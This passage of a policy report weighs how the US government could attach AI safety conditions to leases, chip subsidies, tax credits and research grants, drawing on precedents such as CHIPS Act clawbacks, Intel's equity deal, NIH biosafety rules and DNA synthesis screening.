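Events soon cast doubt on that. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which made them unavailable to the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the program is voluntary in name only. The center is liberal and critical of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group on the right, reaches the same conclusion. The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in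 *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that even without such pressure, a developer that stays out may be at a disadvantage when seeking federal contracts.

The June program weakens the case for a lease condition on hacking tests in particular. At $20 million a day, a 30-day wait costs a developer $600 million, unless the wait overlaps with its own final checks. The hypothetical developer in the tax credit example would have accepted at most 29 days in return for a full credit. Developers that wait 30 days for the government already bear such a cost without a subsidy, and tests required by a lease would add almost no delay if they ran during the same 30 days.

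Outsiders can't tell how well the program works. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough computing or capability threshold, so developers know whether to expect a review.

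The companies have also made promises that go beyond hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they agreed that each would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by the end of January 2027 (Stan, 2026, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of data centers, are not among the six companies.

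### Laws in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased model weights. When they release a new model, they must publish a risk summary and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident.

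Neither law requires an outside audit or a particular level of security. A developer can satisfy either law with a modest plan if it describes the plan honestly and follows it.

The European Union asks for more in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect both the model and its hardware. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue. Companies may sign an accompanying code of practice to show compliance. The code adds outside evaluation in many cases, and signatories also promise some independent evaluators free access and no retaliation for testing in good faith.

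| Rule | Binding | Outside evaluation | Security of weights | Independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leases under the January 2025 order | By contract, until revoked | Agreement with the AI Safety Institute | Federal standards | Nothing |
| June 2026 order | No | Up to 30 days of government access, focused on hacking | No standard for developers | Nothing |
| September 2026 commitment | No | External auditor | No fixed standard yet | Not among the dated pledges |
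| California and New York laws | Yes, New York's from 2027 | Disclosure only | Disclosure only | Nothing |
| EU act and code | Act yes, code no | Mainly through the code | Adequate protection | Access through the code |

According to Brundage and colleagues, the European code fully covers risks from misuse, unintended behavior and information security, but the two state laws fully cover only information security and leave out harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

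Congress could raise the baseline further. According to Tech Policy Press, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. The Center for American Progress also names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to govern the most capable models. Any of these bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when it ends in early January 2027. If the Great American AI Act became law in its present outline, it would make much of an audit condition redundant.

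### What a lease could still add

A new lease condition would now add the most to American developers' existing obligations if it covered security. State laws require developers to describe their defenses, and the European act requires adequate ones, but a lease could require a specific RAND security level and on-site testing to check that it is met. As with the state exemptions, this would work even if the data center's owner trained no models.

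A lease's evaluation terms could cover dangers other than hacking, such as help with biological weapons or models that evade human control, since repeating the government's hacking tests would achieve little. The lease could also require an audit at level 2 with a public summary. Six companies have already promised to hire auditors, so much of the extra cost would come from making the audits more thorough. Developers outside the six would have more to add.

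A safe harbor for researchers would be the easiest addition. Companies that have signed the European code have already drafted something like it and could extend it to American researchers with little effort, but it would be new to companies that haven't signed.

A lease can also add something by requiring what a company already does voluntarily. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research lasted less than a year. If a company had a 10% chance each year of dropping a voluntary practice, it would have about a 12% chance of keeping it throughout a 20-year lease. A lease term would hold the company to the practice for as long as it wanted the land. But tests written in 2026 would be useless long before such a lease ended, so the term should refer to standards that an agency keeps up to date. Executive Order 14141 did this for security by letting the Commerce Department choose the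 standards, though this would also have allowed a later administration to weaken them without changing the lease.

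## Conditions on US semiconductor subsidies

No company signed a lease under the January 2025 order, so its safety terms were never tested. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which has a longer record, provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion of incentives for building factories, according to the CHIPS Program Office (2023), the Commerce Department office that awards the money. None of the Act's conditions concerns AI models. But companies that took a grant accepted limits on their business in other countries and with other partners, and a safety condition would likewise apply beyond the building the government helped pay for.

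### Statutory terms, added terms and preferences

Congress wrote some conditions into the statute. The Commerce Department added others when it invited applications in February 2023, and it encouraged a few more without requiring them. These differences mattered in August 2025, when the department rewrote its agreement with Intel, one of the largest recipients. The first three columns of the table draw on the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* and NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program*, the department's invitation to applicants. The last column draws on Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors.

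| Condition | Origin | What a company stands to lose | Intel after August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major expansion of chipmaking in China for ten years | Statute | The whole grant | Kept |
| No joint research on sensitive technology with listed foreign entities | Statute | The whole grant | Kept |
| Start and finish on time | Statute | A growing share, up to the whole grant | Payment milestones removed |
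| Child care plan, for grants over $150 million | Commerce Department | Eligibility for the grant | Workforce terms removed unless a law requires them |
| Profit sharing, for grants over $150 million | Commerce Department | Up to 75% of the grant | Removed |
| No share buybacks for five years | Preference | A stronger application | Only a ban on using the grant itself for buybacks |

The invitation also requires applicants to show that the money would lead them to make investments they would not otherwise make, a test of additionality that none of the federal tax breaks described earlier includes. Because a company supports its case with its own forecast, it has a reason to understate its expected profit and ask for more. Profit sharing reduces that incentive. If a factory with a $1 billion grant earns far more than the company forecast, the company may owe the government up to $750 million,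 which recovers part of a windfall that officials could not have identified in advance.

The child care condition rests on broad wording in the statute about job opportunities for disadvantaged people. According to GM's *CHIPS ACT*, General Motors, a large buyer of chips, was seeking clarity about the department's authority to impose the condition. An agency that based a safety condition on similarly broad wording could expect developers to question its authority too.

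GM also noticed a gap in the treatment of buybacks. Suppose a company has set aside $1 billion of its own money for a factory and then receives a $1 billion grant. It can spend the grant on the factory and use its own $1 billion to buy back shares, without misusing any public money.

### How the two clawbacks work

A clawback requires a company to repay its subsidy if it breaks a condition. The expansion clawback lasts ten years from the award and covers the company's whole corporate group. It applies to expanding chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the regulation was still in force in June 2026, as eCFR's *Prohibition on certain expansion transactions* shows.

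According to the Commerce Department's FAQ on the clawbacks, an existing factory in one of these countries may add no more than 5% to its capacity over the ten years by building new space or production lines, or 10% if it makes older types of chip. A new factory of any size breaks the rule unless it makes older chips mainly for the local market.

A company must report a planned expansion. The department then has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the agreement. If it would, the company must repay the whole grant unless it proves within 45 days that it has dropped the plan. The department can waive repayment if the company agrees to measures that reduce the risk to national security.

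The technology clawback forbids joint research or licensing with a "foreign entity of concern", a category that includes companies controlled by the Chinese government. It applies only to technologies the department has identified in advance, and only if the company acts knowingly. The penalty is again repayment of the whole grant.

The department has a clear baseline for the expansion rule because wafers are easy to count and each agreement records a factory's starting capacity. The technology rule needs more judgment. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the draft would cover ordinary business activities (SIA, 2023). *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*, by the law firm Crowell, found that the final version covered fewer affiliates and left more to negotiation, but still called the technology standard "amorphous". A requirement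 to test AI models adequately would have the same weakness unless it listed the tests.

### A security condition inside a tax credit

Chip companies can also claim a tax credit for part of the cost of a factory and its equipment. Congress set the rate at 25% in the U.S. Code's *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, and it has since risen to 35%, according to PolicyRisk. A company can't claim the credit in a year when it significantly expands its chipmaking in China. Treasury rules in the Federal Register (2024) add a ten-year recapture rule, which requires a company to pay the credit back if it expands there later.

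The Treasury determines which transactions count as significant in coordination with the Commerce and Defense Departments, according to the definition quoted by the accounting firm EY (2024). The tax code therefore already contains a national security condition that specialist departments help define, while the IRS collects the money. A safety condition would need a similar arrangement.

The semiconductor subsidies are a better precedent for prohibitions than for duties. A chip company keeps its tax credit as long as it doesn't expand in China, and no official has to certify its compliance each year. A duty to test every new AI model would require someone to check the tests, as the Park Service checks restored buildings.

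If all the costs of a $10 billion factory qualified, the credit would be worth $3.5 billion. The Commerce Department expected most grants to cover 5% to 15% of a project's cost, which would add $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. An expansion in China would put the combined $4 billion to $5 billion at risk, at least 70% of it from the credit. The law firm Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022) describes the limits on the credit and the grants as similar but not identical.

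The child care and profit-sharing conditions apply only to the grant, so they cover less of the money than the strictest security condition, which covers most of it. A company that considers child care and profit sharing too expensive can decline the grant and still claim the tax credit.

Companies without profits can also receive the credit, as a payment from the government. The recapture rules cover those payments too. As enacted, the credit is unavailable for factories whose construction begins after December 31, 2026.

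### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Intel signed its original agreement with the Commerce Department in November 2024. It could receive up to $7.8 billion for twelve plants in four states and $65 million for training workers, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2024). The department would pay as the company reached milestones in construction, production and the search for outside customers. Intel also promised to spend at least $35 billion on research in the United States from 2024 through 2028.

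That promise would have been easy to keep. It came to $7 billion a year, while Intel reported recently spending $79 billion on research over five years, or about $16 billion a year worldwide. The promise would have changed Intel's behavior only if the company had planned to cut its research sharply or move much of it abroad. An AI developer's pledge to spend a fixed sum on safety could be just as easy to keep.

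Intel had already said in February 2025 that it would not finish its first Ohio factory until 2030, about five years later than first planned. The company lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, and its new chief executive slowed manufacturing and cut thousands of jobs, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). Under the statute, the department must progressively recover money from projects that miss their target dates, unless it formally finds that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause. The department must report such a waiver to Congress within 15 days but doesn't have to publish it, so outsiders can't easily tell whether Intel missed a target or received a waiver. No repayment under either China-related clawback had become public by then.

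In August 2025, the Commerce Department dropped the milestones from Intel's award and paid the remaining $5.7 billion at once. Until then, it could withhold that money, about 72% of the award, if Intel fell short. Now it would have to demand money back, which is slower and risks a lawsuit.

The government received 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, made up of those unpaid grants and $3.2 billion from a program for military chips. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority ownership of its contract chipmaking business. Taxpayers gain if the shares rise, without the 75% cap that applied to profit sharing, and lose if the shares fall.

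The limits on expansion in China and on joint research remained, and Intel could still lose some or all of the award for breaking them. Terms that the department had added were dropped, and the $35 billion research promise is missing from Intel's list of remaining terms. Congress's terms were evidently harder to remove through negotiation, but the recovery of money from late projects is also missing from the list, even though that term is in the statute. Putting a condition in the statute therefore gives it little protection if the agency in charge loses interest in it.

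How freely Intel agreed is disputed. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warns Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Intel's directors considered the proposed terms unattractive but approved a deal two days later. Richard Paisner, a shareholder, sued the directors and the department in April 2026 (*Paisner v. Tan et al*, Justia, 2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The federal court in Delaware has scheduled a hearing for December 10.

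The department has meanwhile begun regularly taking shares in companies in return for support. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025) warned applicants for research money that the department might expect a stake. Nazzaro (2026) reports in *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* that seven companies signed letters of intent in July 2026 to give up minority stakes for a combined $874 million. Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, has said that the law was never meant for such deals. Taylor-Kale (2026), who ran industrial policy at the Defense Department under President Biden, counts about 30 of them across the government in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground* and welcomes the shareholders' lawsuit.

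An AI developer that accepted public money on safety terms would similarly risk a later administration demanding something else. Government-owned shares would also create a conflict of interest. If the Commerce Department owned part of an AI developer, its investment would lose value if a warning from its own evaluators at CAISI delayed a profitable model.

### Whether too many goals slow a program

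The columnist Ezra Klein argued in The New York Times in 2023 that the chip program was pursuing too many goals at once, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism". In its invitation to applicants, the program asks not only for child care but also for a climate plan, outreach to small and minority-owned suppliers, and investment in the local community, and it strongly encourages union agreements for construction. Each may be worthwhile, but together they could make American factories slower and more expensive to build.

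The department replies that some of these goals help achieve the main one. A chip factory needs thousands of skilled workers, and parents of young children are more likely to take the jobs if they can find child care.

Intel signed its agreement 27 months after Congress passed the law. That is slow, but the department also had to review the environmental effects, examine Intel's finances and negotiate the amount, so we can't tell from the dates alone how much of the delay came from the social terms. Grants of $150 million or less were exempt from the child care and profit-sharing requirements. Comparing processing times above and below that threshold would help, though smaller projects are also simpler to review. Intel's losses seem a likelier cause of its late factories than the child care requirement, so the criticism is more convincing about paperwork delays than about construction delays.

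For AI, the greater danger is that a developer will refuse the subsidy altogether. In the first hypothetical example, a $1 billion subsidy left the developer $520 million better off after it had met a safety condition. If Congress added requirements on energy, hiring and local investment that cost the developer $600 million, it would turn down the subsidy and would not have to meet the safety condition. People who care mainly about safety therefore have a reason to limit the other requirements.

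### OpenAI's request to extend the credit

In a letter to the White House dated October 27, 2025, OpenAI asked the government to extend the 35% chip credit to AI data centers, makers of AI servers, and equipment for the electricity grid. The extension would require Congress to change the statute, which covers only plants whose main purpose is making chips or chipmaking equipment. That limit was still in place in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk.

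The extension would be worth far more than AI developers' current tax breaks. The owner of a $10 billion data center could receive $3.5 billion, in cash if it owed no tax. Under the earlier assumptions of $200 million for tests and security and $20 million per day of delay, an owner that was also the developer would accept a delay of up to 165 days to keep the credit. As with bonus depreciation, however, the credit would often go to a cloud company rather than the developer.

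If half of the $600 billion that Goldman Sachs expects the United States to spend on AI in 2026 qualified, the credit would cost about $105 billion, nearly three times as much as the research credit. Because companies are already building so fast, much of that money would probably pay for projects they would have undertaken anyway, and a safety condition would need to bring large benefits to justify the cost.

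Congress would also have to adapt the ten-year recapture rule. Taking back $3.5 billion because of one late test would be disproportionate, and officials might hesitate to do it. If the amount at risk fell by a tenth each year, a breach after three years would cost the owner $2.45 billion. Also reducing the amount for less serious breaches would make the threat more credible.

### AI Now's proposed conditions

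AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes binding terms for any federal support that Congress doesn't repeal, including grants, loans, tax breaks and fast permits for data centers. It says these terms should not be used to justify new funding. The institute criticizes many CHIPS Act conditions as not legally binding and says officials weakened them in practice. It cites the technology clawback as a stronger model.

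A company that broke a condition would automatically repay a proportional share of its support. Officials would verify compliance themselves, for example by checking jobs against unemployment insurance records and electricity costs against audited utility bills, and would not accept the company's own statement as evidence. After repeated breaches, the company would lose its support, repay it with interest and become ineligible for more.

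The conditions concern labor, energy, water, local approval, executive pay, share buybacks and financial disclosure. None requires a company to test its models, protect their weights or give safety researchers access. Some would be expensive. For instance, data centers could not use power from oil, gas or nuclear plants, which would rule out the gas plants planned for the federal site in Kentucky.

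AI Now's enforcement method could still apply to safety, but independent evidence would be harder to find. Payroll and utility records exist for other reasons, so a company can't easily tailor them to meet a subsidy's conditions. Nobody keeps comparable records of how carefully a developer tests its models. The nearest substitutes are outside audits, CAISI's own results and reports from victims, such as Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack on its systems.

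Automatic repayment would work better for missed deadlines than for disputed test results. It would recover little from bonus depreciation, which mostly postpones tax. A penalty proportional to the delay may also be too small. A developer that received $120 million a year in support and delivered its audit a month late would repay $10 million, the cost of delaying a new model by half a day in the earlier example. The threat of losing all support after repeated breaches would probably influence the developer more.

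## Biosafety rules attached to research grants

The United States has attached safety terms to biology research grants since 1976. A university that takes federal money for this research must also follow the terms in its privately funded projects, but a company that takes none can lawfully ignore most of them.

### Asilomar and the 1976 guidelines

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared it might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few experiments should wait.

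The meeting had no power to bind anyone. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, turned the meeting's ideas into guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. NIH needed no new statute to do this, and it already paid for much of the research. The rules were fairly easy to accept because many of the scientists who had to follow them had called for them. NIH relaxed them from 1978 onward, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

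### Local committees and levels of risk

An institution that takes NIH money for this research must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, including two with no other tie to the institution. The review each project gets depends on its risk.

| Experiment | Who reviews it | When work can begin |
|---|---|---|
| A few of the most sensitive kinds | The committee and NIH | After both approve |
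| Other work with significant risk | The committee | After it approves |
| Low risk | The committee | At once, with notice to the committee |
| Negligible risk | Nobody | At once |

NIH reviews few experiments in advance because university biosafety committees handle most of them. CAISI, which has a small budget, could similarly leave routine tests to a committee inside each AI developer and review only the most capable models itself. The weakness is that most members of such a committee would work for the developer, just as most biosafety committee members work for the university.

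Institutions must report serious accidents and violations within 30 days, and some exposures immediately, according to NIH (2026). Anyone can request the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Since June 2025, NIH has also expected committees to post their minutes online, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes.

The NIH guidelines cover all recombinant DNA research at an institution the agency funds, whoever pays for the project. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year from NIH, and a company pays it $1 million for a project on campus. If the company's project breaks the rules, the university could lose its NIH money, so it has good reason to review that project as carefully as the ones NIH funds.

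Universities accept safety rules that cover all their research because they depend on grant money. The same rules would have much less force at an AI company, which could turn down a small compute grant rather than accept them for all its work.

NIH now wants to extend the rules to natural pathogens, toxins and other biohazards. The draft policy in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would still cover privately funded projects at funded institutions. Each institution would have to give a written assurance of compliance, which NIH would approve for four years at a time. The comment period closed in October, and the draft is still pending.

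### From a pause in 2014 to a ban in 2026

Committees that check whether an experiment is safe to run might not consider whether someone could misuse its results. Concern about misuse is greatest for gain-of-function research, which alters a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous. Supporters hope to learn which natural strains threaten people and to prepare vaccines, while critics fear an accident or theft.

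In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for research that could make the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The pause affected about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them. It ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began sending the riskiest proposals to a panel of experts before deciding whether to fund them.

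A broader policy followed in May 2024 and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that replaced it. NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency would accept no new applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH also ended support for such projects in certain foreign countries and suspended the rest, including collaborations that received no money, according to the notice quoted by the University of Maine.

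The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on July 20, 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous. A single federal body must review projects that might meet that definition, and should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. Researchers must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year.

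An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. For a university that receives $100 million a year, a five-year exclusion would cost $500 million. Even a 1% chance of that penalty is an expected loss of $5 million, so the university has a reason to watch its researchers closely. The threat is less convincing if officials would hesitate to end a university's cancer research over one biologist's false statement on a form.

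The policy exempts purely computational research from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A university could therefore use a federal grant to train an AI model that designs biological agents, though the policy would apply to a proposal to make such an agent. The White House promised a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy does not require any testing of such models.

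Funding agencies had until November 17 to explain how they would apply the policy. Harvard Medical School's list, whose latest entry is from November 16, still describes the guidance as pending. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their internal reviews.

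### Three reviews and forty suspensions

By early 2023, the panel created in 2017 had reviewed only three projects. The low number could mean that few projects were dangerous, or that most of the dangerous ones never reached the panel. That January, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that HHS had not made clear enough which proposals its agencies should send to the panel. It also criticized the lack of public information about the reviews.

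The 2025 order had the opposite problem. It led to the suspension of 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to pathogens. The 40 projects are a small share of the tens of thousands of grants NIH supports, but their researchers have waited more than a year.

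The new definition may not settle the matter. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight, thinks the July policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects it to discourage infectious disease research in general. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

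A grant condition covering "dangerous" AI models could go wrong in the same two ways. If developers decided for themselves which models to submit, CAISI might receive only a few. If officials applied a vague definition strictly, they might delay low-risk models, such as one for medical imaging.

Enforcement against a single grantee can also take years. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used part of an NIH grant to support virus research in Wuhan, China. It submitted a progress report due in September 2019 almost two years late, and NIH concluded that it had not reported one result as promptly as its grant required. HHS's inspector general found that NIH had monitored the grant poorly. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal money for five years in January 2025. The case attracted unusual attention because of the dispute over the origin of Covid-19,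 and an ordinary grantee with a late report might never have faced such a penalty.

Nobody knows how many accidents biosafety rules have prevented. The rules have made universities create committees and keep records, which are easier to count than improvements in safety. If Congress judged a condition on AI subsidies by the number of audits completed, it similarly wouldn't know whether the condition had made research safer.

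### Passing the condition to a DNA supplier

Biologists often order synthetic DNA from companies, which can check both the customer and the sequence and refuse an order that might help someone make a weapon. At first the government only recommended this screening, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* describes.

A White House framework made the recommendation a condition on buyers. From April 26, 2025, researchers spending federal life sciences money could buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2024). The Department of Energy's *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) instructed its grant officers how to apply the rule to research awards.

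Suppliers responded even though the government had given them no grants. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* cites the purchasing rules for federally funded researchers and states that the company complies. A larger supplier, Eurofins Genomics, told its customers about the rules and warned them that screening would become stricter.

Such declarations cost little to make and were hard to check. On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the framework with a policy that adds verification, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.)

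| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Supplier's own declaration | Certification, using screening tools that NIST has verified |
| Testing | No federal testing program | NIST tests suppliers and screeners with mock attacks |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |
| Machines that make DNA in a laboratory | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |

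NIST, the federal standards agency, is part of the Commerce Department, as is CAISI. Researchers must start buying DNA from certified suppliers by July 13, 2027, and machines by October 11. Until then, the 2024 rules apply. If a researcher breaks the new rules, the whole institution can lose its funding, and a false statement may lead to a lawsuit under the law against defrauding the government.

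A supplier's decision to seek certification depends on how much it sells to funded researchers. Suppose that it sells $50 million of DNA a year, keeps 20% of its sales as profit, and would pay $1 million a year to qualify. Losing $5 million in sales would reduce its profit by the same $1 million, so certification is worthwhile if funded researchers account for more than 10% of its sales. Once it has a screening system, it may find it simpler to screen all its customers. A supplier that sells only to private customers has no such incentive.

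Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the step from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wondered whether NIST would receive enough money to do so much work so quickly (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

### Buying AI only from audited developers

A research agency could copy the DNA rule by letting grantees spend federal money only on AI models from developers that have passed an outside audit. The rule would reach companies that never apply for a grant, much as Arbel's proposed credit for customers would reach developers without profits. Public computing programs could apply the same rule to the computing credits they distribute.

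The rule's influence on a developer would depend on how much funded researchers buy from it. Suppose the developer keeps half of that revenue as profit. A safety condition that cost it $480 million a year, as in the first example of a conditional subsidy, would be worth accepting only if those researchers spent at least $960 million a year on its services. They probably spend much less than that with any one developer. A security rule that cost $20 million a year would require only $40 million in annual sales, which is much more plausible. The government could strengthen either rule by applying it to its own purchases too.

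DNA is also easier to screen than AI because a supplier can inspect an order before filling it. An AI developer's most dangerous tests may involve a model that it has not yet offered to customers, as in the Hugging Face attack.

### Laboratories without public money

The penalties in both 2026 biology policies work through federal funding. The July policy requires funded institutions to report potentially dangerous research that private sponsors pay for. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although not doing so may count against them if they later seek federal grants or contracts. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a statute.

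Private laboratories must still follow some laws. Anyone who possesses listed pathogens or toxins must register with the government, whoever pays for the work. A company also needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it tests a new drug on people. Privately funded laboratories mainly avoid the extra oversight attached to grants, including the recombinant DNA guidelines and the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research.

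In the 1970s, most of the people able to do recombinant DNA experiments worked at universities that needed support from NIH, which now spends nearly $50 billion a year. The most important AI laboratories rely on investors and customers instead, so a grant condition modeled on the biosafety rules would apply to almost none of them.

### What biotechnology companies did

People who favor conditions reply that funded institutions can set a norm that others adopt. The early history of biotechnology gives them some support. In 1977, Congress considered several bills to extend the recombinant DNA guidelines to private laboratories, but passed none. The drug company Eli Lilly still asked NIH to review its plans to manufacture insulin with the technique. Other companies set up biosafety committees under a voluntary scheme that protected their trade secrets.

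These companies had reasons to cooperate besides caution. Many of their scientists came from universities where the guidelines were already routine, and a serious accident could have revived the bills in Congress. The companies also needed the goodwill of the regulators who would decide whether they could sell their drugs.

Some cities went further and made the guidelines law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, did so in 1977 after a public dispute over a planned laboratory. Biogen, an early biotechnology company, opened there a few years later, and the city became one of the industry's main centers. The rules evidently did not keep companies away, though few other places had universities that were as strong an attraction.

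But voluntary compliance has not closed the gap. In 2026 NIH is still asking the public how to encourage it at institutions that the agency doesn't fund. No complete record exists of what private laboratories do, because those that never joined the scheme don't have to report to NIH.

DNA suppliers provide a more recent test. Several leading companies began screening orders together in 2009, long before any federal condition. But screening costs money, and they have had to compete with suppliers that skip it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets a goal that more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers by 2030, which suggests that the norm has not yet spread through the industry.

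Insurers and courts could put more pressure on laboratories that ignore the guidelines. An insurer could refuse to cover them, and a court could treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful laboratory does. But insurers set prices from past losses, and recombinant DNA has produced few accidents for them to study or for courts to rule on. AI has already led to more litigation. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI reaches a judgment on whether the company's testing was adequate, the decision may influence other developers more than a condition on university grants would.

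Biosafety review was also short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug. A one-month review adds less than 1% to a ten-year project. If an AI developer releases a major model every six months, the same review adds about 17%, and a rival may use that month to get ahead. A norm that biotechnology companies adopted willingly could therefore be much harder to sustain in AI. The six developers that promised to hire auditors in 2026 have accepted part of such a norm, but they have not yet had to keep it when doing so meant falling behind a rival.

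DNA companies that already screen orders want a law requiring their competitors to do the same. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists industry support among the reasons mandatory screening has political momentum. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own rules. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* reports that the heads of major AI laboratories also support mandatory screening, because AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

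Bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would move in that direction. NTI wants Congress to combine them early in 2027 into a law that covers every supplier, whoever its customers are, and has NIST test the screening tools. NIST already has to develop those tests for federal grantees. This is the best evidence in biology for Arbel's hope that incentives can prepare the way for regulation, although Congress has not yet passed either bill.

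## Legal limits on conditions attached to public money

In the United States, a body that attaches a condition to public money needs the authority to do so, and the condition must not make the recipient give up a constitutional right. NIH could make biosafety a condition of its grants in 1976 under existing law, but the IRS would need a new statute to attach such a condition to the research tax credit. Most of the recent lawsuits over federal grants have been about authority or about which court should hear the case.

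### Who can impose a condition

Congress has the most freedom, because the Constitution gives it the power to tax and spend. No company has a right to the research credit, so Congress could limit it to certified developers, much as it limits the rehabilitation credit to certified buildings. It could also leave the details to an agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a fund for telephone and internet service even though the Federal Communications Commission sets the charges that pay for it, with help from a private company. The Court accepted the company's role because the commission makes the final decisions. Private auditors could probably examine AI developers on the same basis if CAISI made the final decision on each certificate.

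The Treasury and the IRS can fill in details that Congress left to them, such as the rules on rented computers. They can't deny the research credit to a company that meets the statute's tests, and none of those tests concerns safety. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so they would be unlikely to uphold an inventive reading of "research". *Bob Jones* let the IRS apply public policy to charities, but that ruling relied on the traditional legal meaning of charity.

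A president can only direct agencies to use the discretion they already have. That discretion is broad for military land, because the leasing statute lets the Defense Department set terms it considers to be in the public interest. The statute would probably have supported the January 2025 safety terms at military sites. The Energy Department would have had to rely on its own leasing statutes.

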